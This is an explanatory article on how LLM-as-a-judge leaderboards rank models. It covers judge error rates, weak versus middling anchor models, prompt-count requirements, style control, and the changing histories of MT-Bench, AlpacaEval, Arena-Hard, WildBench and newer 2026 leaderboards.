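When a judge can only mark answers right or wrong, a contestant's expected score lies between the judge's FPR and its TPR. A contestant that is always wrong scores at the FPR, one that is always right scores at the TPR, and one that is right half the time scores midway between them. If both rates are the same for every contestant and the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, the expected scores put the contestants in their true order. A single mediocre judge is then enough to rank them, even if its FPR and TPR are unknown.

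Vossler and colleagues then allowed the judge to treat its own answers differently, as it might if it favoured them. The true ranking is still recoverable with at least two judges and four contestants, if each judge's error rates are the same for every model except itself. The method ignores each judge's marks for itself and uses two other contestants as fixed points. In this invented example, models X and Y are both judges and contestants, while C and D are only contestants:

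| Judge | Score for C | Score for D | Score for the other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 66% | Y: 70% |
| Y | 55% | 65% | X: 70% |

X and Y give each other the same score, but they score on different scales. When X is the judge, Y scores 20 points above C, which is 1.25 times the gap between C and D. When Y is the judge, X scores 15 points above C, which is 1.5 times the gap between C and D on Y's scale. X is therefore the better model. We can compare these ratios across judges because a judge's error rates stretch and shift all its scores equally, which leaves the ratios unchanged.

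The requirements are much stricter if the judge's error rates can differ for every model. To preserve the order whatever the models' true accuracies, the judge must be at least as likely to accept the better model's answers as the worse one's, both when they are correct and when they are wrong. It must also accept the better model's correct answers more often than the worse one's wrong answers. The pattern that Zhou and colleagues found generally meets these conditions, since the judges were more lenient towards stronger models on both correct and wrong answers. The example with 90% and 98% acceptance does not meet them.

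### Why three or more marks are harder

A judge with three marks, such as wrong, partly right and right, can hide the true order even if its errors are the same for every contestant. Suppose it awards 1, 2 or 3 points as follows:

| Mark | Contestant A | Contestant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 45% |
| 3 | 60% | 55% |
| Average | 2.20 | 2.55 |

If every mark is correct, B is better. But the judge may give full marks to half of all partly right answers. In that case, 90% of B's answers are partly right and 10% are fully right, so its true average is 2.10. A has no answers marked 2, so it has no partly right answers for the judge to overrate. Its average stays at 2.20, which makes A better. The marks are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one is true.

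A contestant's position on a line is enough to rank it when the judge can give only two marks. With three marks, the judge's error rates form a triangle, and a contestant's true mix of marks depends on its position inside that triangle. Vossler and colleagues prove that different triangles can fit the same scores and imply opposite rankings. Adding more judges or prompts doesn't remove the problem in general.

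Ranking the contestants then requires outside information about the judge, such as how well it separates partly right answers from fully right ones. This matters for MT-Bench and for WildBench's single-answer scores, which use ten-point scales. The proof shows only that some rankings cannot be recovered. If one contestant receives mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, almost any plausible judge would put them in the same order.

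Vossler and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice by having two deliberately modest judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, mark 19 contestants on each of three benchmarks. Many of the contestants were stronger than the judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On two multiple-choice tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, rankings from the judges' average marks had Spearman correlations of 0.92 and 0.88 with the true rankings.

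The confidence intervals were much less reliable. The 95% bootstrap intervals contained a contestant's true rank only 56% of the time on GPQA and 47% on MMLU-Pro. A method that also allowed for uncertainty about the judges raised these figures to 89% and 100%, mostly by making the intervals wider.

Vossler and colleagues tested which rankings depended on the judges' consistency by gradually letting error rates vary more between the ranked models. Even with very large variation, the rankings on GPQA and MT-Bench hardly changed (their correlations with the originals stayed above 0.95). The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems graded with three possible marks, and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, which uses only two. Using two marks therefore did not guarantee a stable ranking.

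How much the models' scores varied helps explain the difference. The models on MT-Bench had widely different scores, from the early Alpaca-13B to GPT-4, while those on Omni-MATH had similar scores. The leading models on a current leaderboard are more like the Omni-MATH group, so their order depends more on whether the judge makes the same errors on each.

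## How the choice of anchor model compresses the top

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can fail to separate the best models if the anchor is much weaker than they are. If the judge only picks a winner, two models that both beat the anchor on a prompt get the same verdict, even if one answer is far better than the other. Arena-Hard's judge also distinguishes clear wins from slight ones, which preserves some of the difference, but two clear wins still count the same.

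### The arithmetic of a weak anchor

On the Elo scale, a contestant with win rate p has this lead over the anchor:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

On the Elo scale, a model that beats the anchor 90% of the time leads it by 381.7 points, and one that beats it 92% of the time leads it by 424.3. The two models are about 43 points apart, but their win rates differ by only 2 percentage points. Against an anchor of about their own strength, the same 43 points would produce a gap of about 6 percentage points, for example 53% against 47%.

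Win rates near 100% also vary less by chance, which makes up for part of the loss. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points at a win rate of 50% and 1.3 points at 91%. But the gap has shrunk by two thirds and the standard error by less than half, so confirming the difference takes about three times as many prompts. In general, the number of prompts needed is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)):

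| Average win rate of the two contestants | Gap produced by 43 Elo points | Prompts needed, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.1 points | 1 |
| 70% | 5.1 points | 1.2 |
| 80% | 3.9 points | 1.6 |
| 91% | 2.0 points | 3.1 |
| 95% | 1.2 points | 5.3 |
| 98% | 0.5 points | 13 |

The compression is small until a model's win rate against the anchor reaches about 80%, then grows quickly. Converting win rates into Bradley–Terry strengths restores the 43-point Elo gap, but the estimates become less precise as the win rate rises. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval is about ±30 Elo points at a 50% win rate and about ±53 at 91%.

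Judge error worsens the compression caused by a weak anchor and makes it harder to notice. If the judge picks the better answer 90% of the time, the contestants with true win rates of 90% and 92% score 82.0% and 83.6%. With this judge, even a model that beat the anchor on every prompt would score only 90%, so a table that stops at 84% has less room left than it seems to. Separating the two contestants takes about five times as many prompts as it would with the same judge and an equally matched anchor.

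### An experiment with 22 anchors

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the anchor matters. Five openly available judges (DeepSeek-V3, two GPT-OSS models and two Qwen3 models) compared every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a later version of the benchmark with 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing ones. Each judge made 173,250 comparisons, for a total of 866,250, and the team released about 900,000 judgements.

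Because every pair of models had been judged, the researchers could treat each of the 22 models in turn as the anchor and work out the ranking the leaderboard would have published. They compared each of these rankings with the one the same judge produced from all pairs, which isolates the effect of the anchor.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, which produced a ranking that had a Kendall correlation of 0.96 with the all-pairs ranking. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, at 0.82. These figures imply that the ranking anchored on Gemma reversed about 5 of the 231 model pairs, and the one anchored on o3 about 21. The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors, so the correlations form an upside-down U when plotted against the anchor's rank.

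When an anchor is too strong or too weak, models often get the same verdict against it, which makes them hard to compare. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so those verdicts were almost useless for comparing the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. Averaged over all pairs, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor, 51% with the weak Llama 4 Maverick and 61% with o3-mini, the highest figure.

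The pattern also appeared on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 older models. Rankings made with two middling anchors, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, had a correlation of 0.96 with the all-pairs ranking. The correlation was 0.82 with GPT-4o as the anchor and 0.60 with the weak Falcon 40B.

### Is the anchor as important as the judge?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the Kendall correlations with the human ranking.

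| Judge | All pairs | Best anchor | Worst anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Changing the judge moves the all-pairs correlation by up to 0.18, while changing the anchor moves the correlation by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The paper's detailed tables give slightly different extremes (e.g. 0.58 and 0.32 for DeepSeek-V3), but the pattern is the same.

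This comparison somewhat exaggerates the anchor's importance. The gap between best and worst will usually be larger among 22 anchors than among five judges, and much of the anchors' range comes from o3 alone. Without o3, the detailed tables give a range of 0.13 to 0.20, about the same as for the judges. The table also doesn't show that a good anchor beats comparing all pairs, because the best of 22 anchors, when picked after the results are known, will have a score that is partly due to luck.

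### How many prompts an anchored leaderboard needs

Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a 5% effect. A sign test, which only counts wins and losses, needs 617 informative prompts for an 80% chance of detecting this lead (at the 5% level, testing in one direction). The total number of prompts is larger:

total prompts = 617 / share of informative prompts

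This gives a requirement of about 1,000 prompts with o3-mini as the anchor and 1,370 with o3, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750. A test that also uses the size of each win would need about 930 with a typical anchor. The benchmark is large enough to detect larger differences, since 250 to 340 prompts in total are enough when one model does better on 60% of the informative prompts.

The totals for a 5% effect are probably too low for the leading models because they use the average share of informative prompts across all pairs. Two leaders that nearly always beat the anchor will usually get the same verdict, so fewer of their prompts are informative. If two models with win rates of 90% and 92% have independent results, only 16% of prompts are informative. The better model comes out ahead on 56% of those, so the test needs about 2,500 prompts in total.

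*Ask Which, Not How Good* uses another method and is similarly cautious. It estimates that with GPT-4o mini as the anchor and one judge, the smallest difference 500 prompts can reliably detect is about 10 percentage points. Of 53 published win-rate improvements the paper collected, 70% were smaller than this. Using 805 prompts lowers the threshold only to 9.8 points because the estimate also counts disagreement between judges as error. Adding a second judge lowers it to about 7. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 11 models and about 20 prompts.

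### A middling anchor can be weak for the leaders

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise leaderboards to choose a middling model as the anchor and to publish its share of informative prompts. A small trial is enough to avoid the worst anchors. Shares estimated from only ten prompts and at least eight models correlated at over 0.9 with those from the full dataset.

But a model in the middle of the field may still be far weaker than the best few. Arena-Hard v2.0 already uses o3-mini, the most informative anchor in the study, for its hard prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists win rates on those prompts of 86.8% for o3 and 77.4% for o4-mini. Separating two models near 87% takes 2.2 times as many prompts as separating two near 50%.

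Newer models have moved further from the anchor. VentureBeat reports Arena-Hard v2 scores of 90.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking and 76.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If both scores use the o3-mini anchor, the models are about 180 Elo points apart, a gap large enough to see despite the compression. The anchor would matter more when comparing Qwen3-Max-Thinking with a model close to it, because detecting a given Elo gap at that level takes almost three times as many prompts as it does near 50%.

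Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept this limit and say that ranking a group of strong models requires a stronger anchor. But a stronger anchor makes weaker models harder to separate. If the leaders are 300 Elo points above the anchor, they beat it 85% of the time. Against a new anchor as strong as they are, they win 50% of the time, but the win rate of a model 300 points below the old anchor falls from 15% to 3%.

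Several anchors can cover a wider range than one, as WildBench's three baseline models do. In the experiment with 22 anchors, adding randomly chosen anchors brought the ranking steadily closer to the all-pairs ranking. But the improvement over one random anchor was smaller than the difference between using a random anchor and using o3, so the choice of the first anchor still matters.

A stronger anchor also makes the judge's task harder, because more of the comparisons are close. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) tested whether judges contradict themselves across three models, such as by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was weaker than most of the contestants, it happened on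 21 to 23% of prompts in both cases. Using a stronger anchor therefore removes one cause of bunching but makes the result depend more on how well the judge handles close comparisons.

### Comparing contestants directly

The alternative is to drop the anchor and compare the models with each other, which makes every prompt without a tie informative. If two models are 43 Elo points apart, the better one should win 56% of direct comparisons, and the sign test needs about 410 prompts to detect the difference. The test needs about 830 prompts if both models are compared with an anchor of about their own strength, and about 2,500 if they beat the anchor 90% and 92% of the time.

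Comparing models directly also avoids a ranking that depends on which model is the anchor. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the anchor on AlpacaEval's prompts, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. One reason is that a judge's preferences do not fit a single scale exactly. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4 Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

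When Xu and colleagues compared all pairs of models and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths, the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.82 to 0.86, with both rankings corrected for answer length. The gain is modest: about four more of the 190 pairs matched their order in the human ranking.

The main drawback of comparing all pairs is cost. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that this takes m × n × (n − 1) verdicts for n models and m prompts, with both orders of the answers. Comparing each model with a separate anchor takes only 2 × m × n. The next table assumes 500 prompts and the Arena-Hard price of about $20 per 1,000 verdicts.

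| Models | Verdicts with one anchor | Cost | Verdicts for all pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | $200 | 45,000 | $900 |
| 20 | 20,000 | $400 | 190,000 | $3,800 |
| 50 | 50,000 | $1,000 | 1,225,000 | $24,500 |
| 100 | 100,000 | $2,000 | 4,950,000 | $99,000 |

With three models, judging every pair takes no more comparisons than judging each model against a separate anchor, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend it for groups that small. They also note that for many papers, researchers need only a few particular comparisons, such as a new method against the one it modifies, and can run those directly without ranking every model.

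A large leaderboard can save money by comparing each new model only with well-chosen opponents. Xu and colleagues propose a method similar to a Swiss-system chess tournament, in which each result updates the new model's estimated strength and determines its next opponent. A model joining a leaderboard of 100 would face 7 opponents instead of 100. In their tests, the method's rankings agreed with human rankings almost as well as those from comparing all pairs.

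*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ranks 66 models with a similar search, using the other models as judges. The search first compares a new model with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until the new model has a rough position. It then compares the new model with its nearest neighbours, such as the two above and the two below, until its position stops changing. This method collects the most verdicts where the order is most uncertain, but those close comparisons are also the hardest to judge.

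Some leaderboards already work without a common opponent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes two, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, in which panels of AI judges compare pairs of submissions on professional tasks. Both anchor their Elo scale to a particular model, but this anchor only sets the level of the scale. Elo ratings express only differences, so one model needs a fixed value, such as 1,600 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on GDPval-AA.

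## What the record of four leaderboards shows

If a leaderboard gets worse at telling models apart once they catch up with its judge, the top scores should draw closer together over time. Scores on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench do bunch near the top. But the organisers often changed the judge, the anchor, the prompts and the scoring method, several of these at once, so the scores alone rarely show the cause.

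| Version | Judge | Anchor | Reason for the change | Leading scores | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, June 2023 | GPT-4 | None | First version | GPT-4, 8.99 out of 10 | – |
| AlpacaEval 1, 2023 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | First version | GPT-4, 95.3% | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, 3 January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Harder anchor, better and cheaper judge | GPT-4o, 51.3% | Organisers judged the important ones again |
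| AlpacaEval 2.0 with length correction, 12 March 2024 | Same | Same | Less reward for long answers | GPT-4o, 57.5% | Recalculated from old verdicts |
| Arena-Hard 0.1, April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023) | First version | GPT-4 Turbo, 82.6% (April); o1-mini, 92.0% (November) | – |
| Arena-Hard 0.1 with style control, 2024 | Same | Same | Chatbot Arena had introduced the same correction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86.4% | Recalculated from old verdicts |
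| Arena-Hard 2.0, spring 2025 | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 | o3-mini (hard prompts) | Fresh prompts | o3, 86.8% (hard prompts) | Need new answers |
| WildBench 2, May 2024 (version 1: March 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 2 70B | Newer user requests | GPT-4o, 35.7 on a scale from −100 to 100 | Version 1 has its own page |

### MT-Bench: bunching below the judge

LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, published the first MT-Bench table in its post *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). GPT-4 was both the judge and the strongest contestant, so the table can't show what happens to models stronger than the judge.

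MT-Bench shows that models weaker than the judge, GPT-4, can receive nearly equal scores and be ranked in a different order than human voters would rank them. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94, Claude v1 7.90 and Claude Instant v1 7.85, a range of 0.09 on a ten-point scale. Human voters on Chatbot Arena gave the same three models Elo ratings of 1130, 1178 and 1156. GPT-3.5 Turbo was therefore first of the three on MT-Bench but last with the voters, 48 points behind Claude v1. GPT-4 was well ahead of all three on both measures. Chatbot Arena used different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

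LMSYS planned to expand MT-Bench from 80 questions to 1,000, but the ratings collected in Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench* still cover only the original 80 conversations. They include 34 models, compared with 28 in the launch analysis, and GPT-4 graded all 34.

### AlpacaEval: a fall of 44 points

In a test of AlpacaEval's first version, 150 of the 805 prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models, according to Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the benchmark's documentation. But GPT-4 scored 95.3%, which left almost no room for a stronger model to score higher. Claude came second with 88.4% and ChatGPT third with 86.1%.

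The organisers replaced the anchor with GPT-4 Turbo on 3 January 2024 to make the benchmark harder and closer to the state of the art. They also made GPT-4 Turbo the judge, because it cost about half as much as GPT-4. The judge's instructions changed on the same day, and it now answered with a single token (a word or piece of a word). The score used the probability the judge gave to each answer instead of a plain win or loss.

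By mid-2024, the leading model, GPT-4o, had a win rate of 51.3%. AlpacaEval's best score had fallen 44 points in about a year, although the best models had improved. The new anchor accounts for much of the drop, since 50% now meant matching GPT-4 Turbo instead of a much older model. The published scores don't show how much the new judge or its new instructions contributed.

Two months later, the organisers corrected the scores for answer length. They had found that just changing how much a model wrote could raise or lower its win rate. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and 23% of the time when told to be concise.

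The correction needed no new verdicts, but it changed the order of some models. In results that Lin and colleagues list next to their own, Llama 3 70B led Claude 3 Opus by 33.2% to 29.1% before the correction and trailed it by 34.4% to 40.5% afterwards. The correction also cut GPT-4o's lead over the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo from 5.2 points to 2.5.

Tatsu Lab's *Releases*, the change notes for AlpacaEval's software, include a bug fix labelled "revert to GPT4 preview 1106", the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. This suggests that an earlier update had switched the software to another version, a small change that could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI has sold several models under the name GPT-4 Turbo, so a leaderboard has to specify the version to keep its scores comparable.

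### Arena-Hard: seven months with the same judge

Arena-Hard has the clearest record of the four because its prompts, anchor and judge stayed the same from April to November 2024. The judge was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The launch table by Li and colleagues ranked 36 models, and the table in its documentation dated 14 November ranked 69.

Most of the original models kept exactly the same scores, including Claude 3 Opus and both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. One exception was Llama 3 70B, which rose from 41.1% to 46.6%. Its average answer length also changed, from 583 tokens to 591, so the organisers had probably collected new answers from it.

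The gap between first and tenth place shrank from 46.2 points to 14.0 points during those seven months. In April the two scores were 82.6% and 36.4%, and in November they were 92.0% and 78.0%.

The weak anchor explains part of this change, but even on the Elo scale the range shrinks from about 368 points to 204. Much of the rest probably reflects real progress by many developers. The version of GPT-4 Turbo that ranked second in April ranked tenth in November, behind eight newer models and the other version of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge may also have missed some differences among the newer models, but we can't tell from these scores.

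The next table gives the leading models in November, before and after a correction for length and formatting.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Score with style control | 95% interval | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 92.0 | 90.8–93.0 | 79.3 | 76.5–81.6 | 1,399 |
| o1-preview | 90.4 | 89.3–91.7 | 81.7 | 79.5–83.8 | 1,193 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 85.2 | 83.8–86.8 | 86.4 | 85.1–87.7 | 691 |
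| Athene-V2 | 85.0 | 83.6–86.7 | 72.1 | 69.6–74.6 | 884 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 84.9 | 83.2–86.7 | 71.0 | 68.2–74.1 | 869 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April) | 82.6 | 80.8–84.1 | 74.3 | 71.9–76.7 | 662 |
| Yi-Lightning | 81.5 | 79.9–83.1 | 66.9 | 63.6–69.6 | 875 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 79.3 | 77.2–81.3 | 82.2 | 80.3–83.8 | 567 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January) | 78.0 | 75.9–80.4 | 73.6 | 71.6–75.6 | 619 |

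The judge is not in the table, but two later versions of GPT-4 Turbo are, with scores of about 80%. Both o1-mini and o1-preview scored clearly higher. Before the correction, o1-mini was about 154 Elo points above the better of the two GPT-4 Turbo versions. If the judge could not recognise answers better than its own, the strongest models would probably have scored close to those versions.

The scores near 85% look more like a ceiling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Athene-V2 and Nemotron were only 0.3 points apart, and their order depended on how the verdicts were combined. Stanford AIMS Lab averages the same verdicts instead of computing Bradley–Terry strengths, which puts Athene-V2 first of the three at 0.716, Nemotron second at 0.715 and Claude last at 0.714.

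### How style control broke up the tie

Style control estimates how much the judge rewards long or heavily formatted answers, then removes that reward from the scores. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ + γd))

Here d measures how much the two answers differ in a feature such as length or number of headings, and γ is the estimated effect of that feature on the judge. Each feature has its own γ and d. The strengths βᵢ and βⱼ then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

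This correction, which changed none of the judge's verdicts, moved the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from third to first and o1-mini from first to fourth. The three models that had been 0.3 points apart were now 15.4 points apart, with Claude at 86.4%, Athene-V2 at 72.1% and Nemotron at 71.0%. They had originally tied because Athene-V2 and Nemotron gained more from their style, which offset weaker results in other respects.

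So the original tie doesn't show that the judge found the three models' answers equally good. A leaderboard can give its best models similar scores even when the judge detects differences between them, if the judge's preferences offset each other.

Length cannot explain all of the correction. GPT-4 Turbo (April) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) wrote answers of similar average length, 662 and 691 tokens. Yet GPT-4 Turbo lost 8.3 points and Claude gained 1.2, probably because their formatting differed.

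The corrected order may still be wrong. A longer answer may contain more useful material, and style control may remove some of the credit for that too. o1-mini's answers were about twice as long as Claude's, so its corrected score depends heavily on how well style control separates style from substance.

Separability among the top five models is 60% in both rankings, so it does not help to choose between them. Both rankings contain models clearly above GPT-4 Turbo. After style control, the best model leads GPT-4 Turbo by about 137 Elo points, so this judge had no fixed ceiling at the level of its own family. It may still have shrunk some of the differences above that level.

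### Arena-Hard 2.0 and the broken series

By November 2024, the leading score against the old anchor had little room left to rise. It had gone from 82.6% to 92.0% in seven months, and another gain of the same size on the Elo scale would have brought it only to about 96.5%.

Version 2.0 followed in spring 2025, according to the file history of LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*, a tool for reading the benchmark's answers and verdicts. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* describes 500 new hard prompts and lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as the judges. Li and colleagues had planned in their launch post to update the benchmark frequently with new prompts, partly to prevent models from training on the test.

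Similar scores from the two versions don't show how much the best models improved between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.4% with style control in 2024, and o3 later scored 86.8% on the hard prompts of version 2.0. In 2024, a score of 50% meant matching a GPT-4 from March 2023, but in version 2.0 it means matching o3-mini on a different set of prompts, according to a different judge.

A score labelled "Arena-Hard 2.0" is incomplete without the judge's name and a note on whether it includes style control. Similarly, o1-mini's "Arena-Hard 0.1" score is 92.0% in one of the two tables and 79.3% in the other.

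If the organisers had tested the same models in both versions, the overlap could help connect the two series of scores. When the prompts are new, this requires every old model to write new answers. Some models are no longer available by then, so their scores can only stay in the old table.

### WildBench: one judge, several scores

WildBench compares the same answers with three different anchors. In the main results from Lin and colleagues, the judge and tasks also stay the same, so any change in scores between anchors is caused by the anchor.

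| Contestant | Reward against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 46.3 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April) | 0 | 45.3 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −4.4 | 37.9 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −20.4 | 34.3 | 46.3 |

Points here are average rewards multiplied by 100. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Claude 3 Opus is 20.4 points when GPT-4 Turbo is the anchor, but only 11.0 with Claude 3 Haiku and 12.1 with Llama 2 70B. Weak anchors would be expected to compress the gap this way, but they don't shrink every gap. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro grows from 4.4 points to 7.4 and 8.4 with the same changes of anchor, so the judge's preferences don't fit a single scale exactly.

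The method of judging has an even larger effect on the leaders. For its single-answer scores, WildBench subtracts 5 from the average mark out of 10 and multiplies the result by 20, so a perfect 10 becomes 100. GPT-4o's 65.3 therefore corresponds to an average mark of 8.27, and Claude 3 Opus's 63.1 to 8.16. Rescaling turns this gap of 0.11 into 2.2 without making it more reliable.

When the judge marks each answer separately, GPT-4o leads Claude 3 Opus by 2.2 points, about 4% of the distance between the best and worst models in the table. When the judge compares answers directly, GPT-4o's lead is 15.6 points, or 14% of the corresponding distance in that table. The judge is the same in both tables, so the separate marks obscured a difference that it could detect.

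WildBench later added an Elo rating, called WB-Elo. The organisers worked out the result of each pairing from the single marks, which cost about $250 for 50 models. Comparing every pair directly would have cost about $18,000, according to *WB ELO*, a description of the method. Because WB-Elo contains no direct comparisons, it can't recover differences that the marks missed.

### One judge family, opposite orders

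Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench all used versions of GPT-4 Turbo as judges in 2024, but they did not all rank GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in the same order. The judge alone therefore probably did not determine the order at the top.

| Leaderboard | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Arena-Hard with style control | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 51.3 | 46.1 |
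| AlpacaEval 2.0 with length correction | 57.5 | 55.0 |
| WildBench reward | 35.7 | 34.6 |
| WildBench single marks | 65.3 | 64.7 |

Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. Differences in the tasks may also be responsible, since GPT-4o could be weaker at one kind of task and stronger at another. Lin and colleagues count over 57% of Arena-Hard's prompts as coding or debugging, compared with 6% of AlpacaEval's. The anchors and the instructions to the judge also differ.

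The leaderboards disagree more clearly about a smaller model. A version of Llama 3 8B trained with a method called SimPO scored 44.7% on AlpacaEval after length correction, ahead of both Claude 3 Opus and the much larger Llama 3 70B. On Arena-Hard it scored 33.8%, far below Claude's 60.4%, and on WildBench it ranked below both models. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its instructions to the judge. This surprising result near the top of AlpacaEval came from a model that was probably much weaker than the judge.

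AlpacaEval 2.0 changed the judge, anchor, judging instructions and scoring all at once, and Arena-Hard 2.0 changed the prompts, anchor and judge. If either new version separates the leading models better than its predecessor, any one of these changes could be responsible.

### Which of the four are still maintained

WildBench shows the clearest signs of neglect. In late 2025, its documentation still listed models from mid-2024, such as Gemma 2, as waiting to be tested. The page for its first version, Allen AI's *WildBench-V1-legacy*, showed only an error message in September 2025. The benchmark is still available through Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a collection of tests whose documentation now refers users to a maintenance-mode policy.

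AlpacaEval's own table is a poor guide to current models. Its top entry is an adversarial "null model", according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software company Klu. A null model returns the same text whatever the prompt, so it can rank high only by fooling the judge. Klu considers Arena-Hard better maintained.

Developers can still run AlpacaEval themselves. EvalScope, a testing toolkit from another developer, includes the benchmark as *alpaca eval*. In September 2026, its default judge for the benchmark was still GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. The toolkit doesn't support length correction, so its results are comparable with AlpacaEval's uncorrected scores, such as GPT-4o's 51.3%, but not with the corrected scores that the leaderboard shows by default.

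Keeping an old judge makes scores comparable over time, but the gap between the judge and the models it ranks grows. Arena-Hard 2.0's judges date from spring 2025. By September 2026, the newest models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both listed in the *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A team that tests such a model on Arena-Hard with the original judges is using a much older model to assess it.

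### AI-judged leaderboards in 2026

Newer leaderboards update their judges more often. One is GDPval-AA, whose 220 tasks come from 44 occupations and include producing spreadsheets and slides. The judges aren't shown which model produced each submission, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. At first, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge. On 15 June 2026, a rotating panel of three leading models replaced it to reduce the influence of any single judge, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

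The same update changed the rating scale so that the work of human experts corresponded to about 1,000 points. The current version, 2.1, fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 instead. Readers therefore need the version number to interpret a rating, even though the leaderboard is only about a year old. VentureBeat reports that, within a version, the organisers freeze each model's rating when they evaluate it, so models that join later don't change it.

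Agent Arena, which Arena opened in June 2026, measures how AI agents behave in real user sessions. One of its scores concerns Bash, a language for giving a computer text commands. Until 12 October, Arena used fixed rules to decide whether a command had failed because of the agent's mistake. These rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors that other commands had hidden. Arena replaced them with a language model that it did not name in the changelog.

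Arena changed the formula on the same day it introduced the new judge. The old score measured how quickly an agent recovered from an error, so agents that made no errors got no credit. The new one counts failures per command. Many models changed position, but the separate effects of the judge and the formula are unknown. Arena promised to publish recalculated scores for earlier results, which would at least measure all the models the same way.

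A similar flaw had affected Agent Arena's "steerability" score, which measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. The newest models needed fewer corrections, but the score gave them no credit for avoiding mistakes. On 30 September, Arena began scoring every turn it could assess, including those that needed no correction. A better judge would not have revealed the strongest models' advantage, because the scoring rule had left it out.

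The AutoBench leaderboard deliberately uses judges weaker than its best contestants. In its fourth run, in November 2025, 21 language models scored the answers of 33 contestants on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges ranged from the small Phi-4 to mid-level models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The organisers did not use the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges because they cost too much.

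GPT-5.1 came first with 4.49, and Gemini 3 Pro was third with 4.39. GPT-OSS 120B, a much cheaper model that was also one of the judges, was just below it with 4.37. The top scores were even closer in mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored 4.31, 4.30 and 4.29.

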